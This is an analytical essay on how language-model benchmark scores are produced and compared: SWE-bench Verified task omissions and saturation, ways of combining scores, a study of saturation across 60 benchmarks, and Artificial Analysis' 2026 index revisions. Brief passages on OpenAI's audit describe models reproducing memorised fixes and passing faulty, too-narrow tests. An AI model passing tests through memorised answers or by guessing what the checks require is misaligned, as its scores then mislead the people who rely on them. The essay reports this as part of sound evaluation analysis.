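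OpenAI's own later measurement put GPT-5 at 72.8%, 1.7 points behind the score Anthropic had published for Opus 4.1. Leaving out the 23 tasks could have hidden this gap by itself only if those tasks were much harder for GPT-5 than the rest. If nothing else had changed between the two measurements, the later score would mean that GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23, or 29%.

Other things may well have changed between August and November, though. In August OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and the November announcement doesn't mention one. In November all models used a harness (the software that lets a model read files and make changes) with a particular editing tool, but the August announcement doesn't describe its harness in enough detail to compare the two. OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about the same with two different tool formats, so the format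 alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 2.1 points. Part of the drop could also be chance variation between runs. The November score makes it more plausible that leaving out the tasks inflated GPT-5's August score, but it doesn't show by how much.

### How much the set-up matters

Even on the same 500 tasks, the two launch scores wouldn't have been directly comparable. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and reported its score without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and was run with its special prompt.

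Independent evaluators who each ran several models through a single set-up ranked them differently. SWE-bench (2025) tested GPT-5 with a deliberately simple agent and found it level with Claude Sonnet 4 and behind Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives the scores as 67.6% for Opus 4 and 65.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered its score. Vals AI, using a different harness, ranked GPT-5 first by 3.8%; the previous leader was Claude Sonnet 4. None of these results establishes whether GPT-5 is better than Opus 4.1, but the differences between them are several times larger than 0.4 points.

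Even specialists found it hard to tell how OpenAI had produced its number. SWE-bench's post seems to be mistaken in assuming that OpenAI used Agentless, a system that proposes many separate edits and picks the best one. OpenAI had switched to an internal tool-using agent for o3-mini, and its GPT-5 announcement counts the model's tool calls.

### Tasks that can't run and tasks the model fails

An omission is innocent if the same tasks would be removed whatever the model answered, and selective if the model's failures influence which tasks are removed. For example, it is innocent to leave out a test that needs the internet when the machine running it has no access. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%. If its developer removes 23 tasks at random, the score will stay close to 70%. If the developer instead removes 23 of the 150 tasks that the model failed, the score rises to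 73.4%. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a footnote that gives only the number of tasks removed.

Some scoring rules keep every task but leave out some attempts, depending on what the model did. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI allowed five attempts per task and averaged the success rate over only those that produced a valid, non-empty change to the code. If only two attempts produced such a change and both passed the tests, the task scored 100%, whereas counting the other three as failures would have given 40%. OpenAI disclosed the rule and replaced it with a plain average over four attempts for o3-mini and later models.

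Even a rule chosen in good faith can favour one model. Software that is difficult to install may also be difficult to repair, so removing those tasks may make the benchmark easier. The rule also has to apply to every model in the comparison. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved on o3, from 69.1% to 74.9%, isn't distorted in the same way, because both scores exclude the same 23 tasks. (The special prompt is a separate matter; OpenAI reports that it didn't help o3.) The omission becomes a problem when someone compares 74.9% with a score from a lab that ran all 500 tasks.

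The names of omitted tasks are more useful than their number for judging an omission, because anyone with a working set-up can run the known correct solutions and see whether the tests are faulty. Evidence that the list predates the model also helps. OpenAI gave the names and the reason, and its earlier announcements provide the dates, which together make a strong case that this omission was innocent. Checking whether it affected the order of the two models would require each model's result on every task, which neither launch announcement includes.

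## Saturated tests and what they do to an average

About six months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026 the three best models each solved more than 96% of its 500 tasks, so it is clearly saturated. In a plain average, a saturated benchmark adds nearly the same number to every model's total, which shrinks the gaps between their averages. If a publisher first converts the scores to ranks or standardises them, tiny differences near the ceiling count as much as large ones elsewhere, even when the tiny ones are mostly noise.

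### Smaller gaps or amplified noise

The following invented scores show both effects. Three models differ clearly on two hard tests but score within 0.6 points of one another on each of three saturated tests.

| Invented test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard 1 | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| Hard 2 | 51 | 45 | 39 |
| Saturated 1 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Saturated 2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.2 |
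| Saturated 3 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.6 |

Four ways of combining these scores give two different leaders.

| Combining rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two hard tests | 56.5 | 49.5 | 42.5 | A |
| Average of all five tests | 80.3 | 77.8 | 74.9 | A |
| Average rank on all five (lower is better) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | B |
| Average standardised score on all five | −0.24 | 0.73 | −0.49 | B |

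Adding the saturated tests to the plain average cuts A's lead from 7.0 points to 2.5. Most of the drop is dilution, since the lead would have fallen to two fifths of 7.0, or 2.8, even if the models had tied on the saturated tests. B's small leads on those three tests account for the other 0.3. They add up to 1.4 points, too few to overcome A's total lead of 14 points on the hard tests. In a plain average, saturated tests change the order only when the models are almost level on everything else.

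A diluted gap isn't necessarily misleading, since a company whose work resembles the saturated tests may want to know that all three models would do that work about equally well.

Standardising a test's scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives every test the same spread. On Hard 1 the standard deviation is 6.5 points, so A's 8-point lead over B becomes 1.22 standard deviations. On Saturated 2 the standard deviation is only 0.16 points, so B's 0.4-point lead becomes 2.45, twice A's lead on Hard 1.

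Ranks ignore the size of gaps, so B's gap of 0.4 points counts as much as A's gap of 8, but rescaling a task's scores doesn't change the ranks. *What are the best systems?* (2022) shows that multiplying one task's scores by a large enough number can distort a ranking based on averages by any amount.

The noise in this example is chosen to favor B. If A and B were equally good on the saturated tests, each of those results would be a coin flip. B would then win all three, and so a majority of the five tests, one time in eight. With nine saturated tests and the same two hard ones, B would win a majority about one time in four.

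Dehghani and colleagues describe one remedy, sorting scores into buckets one percentage point wide and giving every model in a bucket the same rank. In the example, this makes the models tie on all three saturated tests and puts A back in first place. However, models that score 96.9 and 97.1 would still fall into different buckets.

Chance variation also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gaps between models. Suppose one model fails 12% of 500 tasks and another fails 8%. The gap is 4 points, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.9 points if the two results are independent. If both models improve until they fail 3% and 2%, the ratio between their failure rates is unchanged, but the gap is 1 point and the standard error is 1.0. The lead has dropped from about two standard errors to one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that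 results become deceptive at this stage because large improvements in capability produce small increases in score.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

A simple way to identify saturated benchmarks is to set a threshold, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts at 90%. The paper measures how well a benchmark separates models by the standard deviation of their scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 paper by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a statistical definition instead. It counts a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level models can apparently reach. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and the scores of better models may differ again.

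Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions of 1:

**standard error of the difference = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n )**

**R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference**

**S = exp(−R²)**

Here n is an "effective" test size, which the study sets to the square root of the number of questions. S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The study calls saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9.

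The researchers collected benchmarks mainly from 61 evaluation reports by large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, so their sample resembles the benchmarks in release tables. Of the 60 text benchmarks they analysed, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The combined share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old.

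The count of 29 depends heavily on the effective test size. On MATH-500, for example, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. If the effective size is the square root of 500, about 22 questions, the standard error is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. If the effective size is all 500 questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, R rises to 1.4 and S drops to 0.14, which counts as low. The top models are hard to tell apart in either case, because even a gap of 1.4 standard errors is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

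Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically. They also report how the categories change under other settings:

| Change to the index | Benchmarks that stay in the same category | Correlation with the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Use the full number of questions | 18.3% | 0.92 |
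| Ignore the number of questions | 23.3% | 0.88 |
| Compare the best model with the third best | 48.3% | 0.92 |

The order of the benchmarks barely changes, but most of them change category. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated. Using the full number of questions would lower S for every benchmark with a gap at the top, so the count of 29 could only stay the same or fall.

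The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best model's score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated suite, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but LiveBench still falls in the very high category.

The study's age trend isn't statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as only suggestive. But in a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Part of the size effect comes from the index's formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

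Keeping the test data private gave no clear protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with free-form answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age.

The 16 multilingual benchmarks were saturated less often than the 44 English-only ones. They were also younger, at 32.9 months on average compared with 48.9, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference in saturation to age. This is plausible, but the age trend is too weak to confirm it. Whatever the cause, a multilingual test with a wider spread of scores has more influence on a plain average than a saturated English test.

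### A lead of three tasks

Vals AI lists three models at the top of SWE-bench Verified as of September 1, 2026: Claude Opus 5 with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. They solved 485, 482 and 481 of the 500 tasks. All three used the same simple harness, so the differences in set-up that complicated the comparison of GPT-5 with Opus 4.1 don't arise here. The formula above, with n = 500, gives these results:

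| Comparison | Tasks apart | Gap in points | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0.6 | 1.13 | −1.6 to 2.8 |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.4 to 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0.2 | 1.19 | −2.1 to 2.5 |

Every interval includes zero, so sampling error alone could explain each lead. By the same calculation, the first model that Opus 5 clearly leads is the eighth, Kimi K3, which scored 93.4%.

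This calculation treats the models as if each had been tested on a separate sample of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them task by task instead, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, and this shared difficulty then cancels out. A full comparison requires each model's result on every task, but the totals are enough to work out the best case for Opus 5, in which it solved every task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved and three more. If the models were equally good, each of those three tasks would be equally likely to go to either model, and all three would go to the same one with a probability of one in four. For the four-task gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the probability is one in eight. The usual standard is one in twenty or less, which no lead of fewer than six tasks (1.2 points) can meet.

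Breaking the score down by difficulty doesn't help much either. Vals AI lists 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all of them and Opus 5 solved 38. This reverses the order at the top, but the difference is again only four tasks.

Adding tasks reduces sampling error slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the part of a winner's score that is due to luck takes about four times as many tasks. Averaging several runs may be an easier way to reduce noise, because it reduces the effect of randomness in the models' answers. On MATH-500, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this randomness usually added more than twice as much noise to a comparison as the choice of questions did.

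Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark would add only 0.09 points to a plain average of nine benchmarks. With rank aggregation, the same lead would count as two places.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A score near 100% can't by itself establish that models have mastered a task, as SWE-bench Verified shows. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it on February 23, 2026. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test.

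OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark:

- **Tests that are too narrow (49 tasks).** These reject correct solutions because of details that the task description doesn't require. In one task from the Pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
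- **Tests that are too wide (26 tasks).** These check for work that the description doesn't ask for. One SymPy task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- **Other faults (7 tasks).**

OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. But 82 faulty tasks are still more than the 25 to 50 implied by Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

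The other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning included the name of the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

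If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks from their descriptions, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, so the plateau near 80% looked like a ceiling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview* had held back an analysis of the scores because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that the benchmark wasn't yet saturated when scores stagnated in February.

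Opus 5's score of 97.0% leaves only 15 failures, so if the tests haven't changed since the audit, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty. It may have memorized the original fixes or guessed what the tests required from conventions in the surrounding code. Some of its solutions could also be honest, since OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which means some may be solvable.

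Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of Mythos Preview's gains on SWE-bench. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on the model, notes that the gains persisted when Anthropic removed tasks the model might have memorised, however strict the filter. But the filter can remove only the tasks where it detects memorisation, and remembering a single function name could be enough to pass a test that is too narrow.

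Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good solution either. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review code changes that had passed. The maintainers would have accepted only about half. The tests therefore reject some correct work and accept some that maintainers wouldn't use, so a score of 97% is stronger evidence that models can pass the tests than that they have mastered software repair.

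### Reasons to keep a saturated test

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are in the comparison. In an online discussion in April 2026, ofirpress, a co-creator of SWE-bench, agreed that the Verified set was saturated at 93.9% but pointed out that models below that level still had room to improve. The Vals AI list supports this, with 88 entries scoring from 7.8% to 97.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 54.4% and GPT OSS 120B, an openly available model, scores 33.6%, a gap of 21 points that sampling error can't explain. For someone choosing among small or older models, SWE-bench Verified may separate the candidates better than a newer test on which they all score close to zero. Faulty tasks and training exposure still affect those scores but are unlikely to account for gaps this large.

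Equal scores also make it easier to compare models on other properties, such as price. In the Vals AI runs, Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10. A buyer who accepts that the two are about equally good at these tasks could reasonably choose by price, at least for similar work.

Saturated tests can also show when a model gets worse. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should have a pass rate near 100%. It suggests reusing a capability test as a regression test once models reliably pass it. A drop from 97% to 90% on 500 tasks is about 4.5 standard errors, so it would be a clear warning even on a benchmark that can't rank the best models.

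A saturated test can serve these uses without counting towards an average of the best models. A publisher can report it separately from the main index, and Artificial Analysis removed saturated tests from its index during 2026. Vals AI went further and archived SWE-bench Verified. It keeps the old results online but no longer runs the benchmark on new models, so its list can still help people choose among older models but won't show whether a new one has become worse at these tasks.

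## One index and its changing tests: Artificial Analysis in 2026

Artificial Analysis published five main versions of its Intelligence Index between January and October 2026. It did more than remove saturated tests, and by the last version none of January's ten tests remained in the same form. News sites, software vendors and bloggers copy the scores, often without the full version number. Some models have scores under several versions, which show how much changing the tests can move the same model's average.

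### Five versions in ten months

| Version | Release | Added or upgraded | Removed | Leader at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.2 (50) |
| 4.1 | June 16 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench | Claude Fable 5 (60) |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Claude Fable 5.1 |
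| 4.3 | September 7 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) |
| 5.0 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

The three tests removed in January covered general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming, and the best models had nearly mastered them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.68% on AIME 2025, the mathematics test. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, has invested in Artificial Analysis. The replacement tests were much harder. GDPval-AA tests models on producing documents, spreadsheets and other office work, AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers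 to factual questions, and CritPt consists of unpublished physics problems, of which the best model solved 11.6%.

The index's top score fell from 73 under version 3.0 to 50 under version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, and the order of the models changed slightly. AIgazine had reported GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 73 under version 3.0, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. Under version 4.0, Opus 4.5 passed Gemini 3 Pro, 49 to 48.

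In June, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, because it no longer separated the best models. It also gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. GDPval-AA became the largest component at 20%, followed by Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer's command line) at 16% and τ³-Banking (customer service) at 14%.

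Artificial Analysis listed the leader in June as Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback", so its score of 60 describes a service in which a second model can take over. That is reasonable to measure for customers who would buy the service, but it makes a poor comparison with a single model that people download and run themselves. Fable 5 was also unavailable at the time, so Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, was the highest-scoring available model.

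A small update in August, version 4.1.1, kept the same tests but changed the AI models that grade three of them and adopted a corrected version of τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis reported that most scores moved by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. In July, the top three models spanned only three points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

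Artificial Analysis had been saving larger changes for version 5. When it released version 4.2 in September, it explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major model launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it considered the test saturated. It added AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf, partly to make the tasks more realistic. It also wanted to make the index harder to game, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%.

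Version 4.3 followed three days later. Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a broader range of business software, and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench. These two tests made up only 15% of the index, but GPT-6 Astra moved from second place under version 4.2 to a tie with Fable 5.1. Astra led Fable 5.1 on the new Terminal-Bench by 59.1% to 52.0%, which gave it a 0.7-point advantage in the index. The company's changelog dates its first article on Astra to September 3, so the model went through three versions of the index in five days.

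The October revision was the largest. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks done at the command line. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, with HLE-Diamond, a refined version. It again emphasized realistic tasks and private material, and private material now carries 60% of the weight.

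The weights of some tests changed quickly. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in June, half as much in early September and none by the end of October. τ³-Banking entered with 14% in June, dropped to 5% on September 4 and left on September 7. The clearly agentic tests together made up 50% of the index in June, 40% in September and 60% in October. Saturation can explain why the index had to drop IFBench and GPQA Diamond, but it doesn't determine how much an office project should count compared with a physics problem.

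### The current weights

Version 5's four equally weighted categories are knowledge work (the first three tests in the table below), coding (the next two), science (the next two) and general (the last two). The task counts and weights come from Artificial Analysis's methodology page. Dividing a test's weight by its number of tasks gives the index points that depend on a single task.

| Test | Tasks | Weight | Index points per task | Best model in October |
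|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% | (Elo rating) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 0.008 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.11 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 0.21 | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 0.25 | GPT-6 Astra |
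| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% | 0.003 (accuracy part) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest average but came first on only three of the nine tests. Five other models led the other six, so a publisher with different priorities could have ranked a different model first using only reasonable tests.

One CritPt problem counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond, and the whole science category depends on 110 tasks. If each task is scored pass or fail, the choice of science tasks alone gives Opus 5.5's index score a standard error of about 1.2 points. The real figure is somewhat lower, because Artificial Analysis runs each task three or five times, and some of the error cancels when two models attempt the same tasks. But Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only one point, 58 to 57, which is too little to say with confidence which model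 is better, even at the index's mix of work.

### Before and after version 4.1

Several models have scores from just before and just after the June revision. MEO Advisors, a website that republishes the index, copied the version 4.0 scores on June 7, nine days before the change. In that copy, Opus 4.8 scores 4.1 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which matches the 4-point increase Artificial Analysis reported in May. The score for Kimi K2.6 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on April 30.

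| Model | Weights | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Closed models are available only through a company's service.

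Opus 4.8's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from 9.9 points to about 12, though it could be anywhere from 11 to 13 because the later scores are whole numbers. The other three open models lost more than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. MiniMax M3, the best open model in the table under version 4.0, went from 6.7 points behind Opus 4.8 to about 12 behind.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, lost as much as most of the open models, so the revision did not favour closed models as such. DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowed its gap with Gemini from 5.7 points to about 2, and overtook Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro by only one or two points. The extra weight on agentic tasks probably explains part of this pattern, but it is hard to say how much, because Artificial Analysis changed the weights, upgraded three tests and removed a fourth all at once.

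A change in a test's scale can look like a change in a model's ability. In May, Opus 4.8 had an Elo rating of 1,890 on GDPval-AA, 121 points above GPT-5.5. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis set the performance of human experts to 1,000, introduced a panel of AI judges and let models work for longer. Opus 4.8's rating fell by 252 points to 1,638, but its lead over GPT-5.5 stayed nearly the same, at 107 points. Readers can infer almost nothing about Opus 4.8's ability from the drop.

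### Falling scores from unchanged models

The September revisions lowered scores further, while version 5.0 raised some and lowered others. The next table shows seven models' scores in each version, with gaps where a score is missing.

| Model | 4.0 | 4.1 or 4.1.1 | 4.3 or its updates | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 41.8 | |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 26 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 63 | 51 | |
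| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 59 | 47 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | | 53 | 36 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | | 51.8 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 53 | 57 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell by more than half between June and September, and Opus 5's fell from 63 in early August to 51 on September 7. These drops aren't evidence that either model got worse, because the tests became harder and their weights in the index changed.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell by the same amount and stayed 4 points apart, but DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an August update of DeepSeek's model, fell by 17 points. Its score of 53 follows from an August 17 post on Simon Willison's weblog, which puts Qwen 3.8 27B one point behind it at 52. The gap between the DeepSeek model and Opus 5 therefore grew from 10 points to 15.

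No fixed formula can convert scores from one version to another. GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points in the move to version 5.0, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fell from at least 42 points under version 4.3 to 32 under 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 probably fell too, since Artificial Analysis later listed it at 23, presumably under version 5. Subtracting the average drop from every old score would give badly wrong results for all three models.

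A rough version label like "v4" doesn't solve the problem, because it fits both 61.4 and 41.8 for Opus 4.8. The 41.8 comes from a page by FlowHunt, a software vendor, which uses that label and also lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 51.8. The page's figures must date from version 4.3 or one of its updates, because 51.8 would have put GPT-6.1 Sol third in the September 7 ranking, and it wasn't there.

Sebastian Raschka takes more care with the index scores in his gallery of model designs. He keeps version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores in separate fields, lets readers sort by either, and records the date of each update. The update script checks the exact model and index version, and stops if it can't read a page, so that an old score isn't mistaken for a new one.

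Few models in the gallery have scores under both versions, which limits its use for comparing how the two versions rank models. On November 2, only 15 of its 110 entries had a version 5.0 total. The others had "N/A" in that field, even if they had an older score. A ranking by version 5.0 therefore leaves out most of the gallery, and a model can rise in it just because Artificial Analysis hasn't published new scores for its competitors.

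Globaia, which charts AI progress since 2023, used the Intelligence Index until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch AI's index because version 5 of the Intelligence Index covered only the newest models and could no longer show the whole period.

### Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

When Artificial Analysis released version 5.0, it reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12. The increase comes mainly from the new tests, rather than from open models falling behind during October.

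The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It scored 46 points, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Artificial Analysis published enough individual scores to trace most of the difference. Kimi's score on FrontierCode was at most 28%, because that was the best result of any open-weight model.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
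| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These four tests make up half of the index's weight and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. All four were new or upgraded in version 5.0. On the other half of the index, the two models scored nearly the same, and Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

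Harder tests can also widen the gaps between all models. Scores at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, give a rough idea of how much version 5.0 did this. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at different settings were up to 10 points apart under version 4.3 and 20 points apart under version 5.0. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap between low and maximum effort grew from 20 points to 29. If the new version widens gaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2, a 3-point gap should become 4 to 6 points. The remaining growth to 12 would then come from the choice of tests, on which open models are relatively weak. This is only an estimate, since extra reasoning may help more with some kinds of task than others, and a rounded gap of 3 points could really be 2 or 4.

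The selection of CritPt problems is one reason the gaps between models look larger on the index. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, which makes sense for telling the best models apart. For any two models that solve all of those 30, the gap on the remaining 40 is 1.75 times as large as on the full set, so a lead of 16 points on the 40 would be about 9 points on all 70.

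The gap also depends on what counts as open. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on October 27. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which puts them 26 points behind Opus 5.5 instead of 12.

New models have also narrowed the gap within a single version. After the June revision, the best open models were about 12 points behind Opus 4.8 and 16 behind Fable 5. A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the same version, 4.1, within three points of the leader. The tests had not changed, so this was real progress by an open-weight developer.

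### Is it better to revise or to hold still?

An index that never changed would have been easier to follow, but it would have become less useful for comparing the best models as its tests became saturated. Labs also have time to train towards fixed public tests, deliberately or not.

The day after version 5.0 was released, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) that raising scores is expensive but people know how to do it, while there is no comparable recipe for making meaningful tests at the frontier. He wrote, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". The difficulty of choosing what to test is a good reason to be patient with an evaluator that keeps changing its tests, but also a reason not to treat any one version as the correct measure.

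Private tests involve a similar trade-off, because they make it harder for labs to prepare for the questions but also keep outsiders from checking most of the material behind 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by describing its methods in detail and publishing sample sets for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, two of its own tests that together make up 30% of the index. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the work in AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to limit any bias towards their own model families, but any remaining bias would not help the leading open-weight models, which come from other labs.

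Making the tests harder also makes them less useful for comparing weak models. In *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, Raschka lists scores from October 17, shortly before version 5.0. GLM-4.7, which led the open-weight models in January with 42 points, is down to 17.4. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B both score 4.8, and Gemma 3 270M scores 5.1, though it is about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3 8B. An average that can't separate these models doesn't help someone choose one for a phone. Some of the tests that Artificial Analysis retired would probably work better for that.

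One option is to keep the revised index for current comparisons and use a separate scale to track progress over time. The Substack writer datamager, who built such a scale, cites the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its questions change every year, but nobody's score drops because a new set is harder. Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a similar scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. The method can correct for harder tests, but the result still depends on which skills the tests cover.

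A gap between models can also be expressed in time instead of points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A delay of three months is easier to interpret than a gap of 12 points, and stretching the scale doesn't increase it. The delay can still change with the mix of tests, because a model may be three months behind in coding and much further behind in science.

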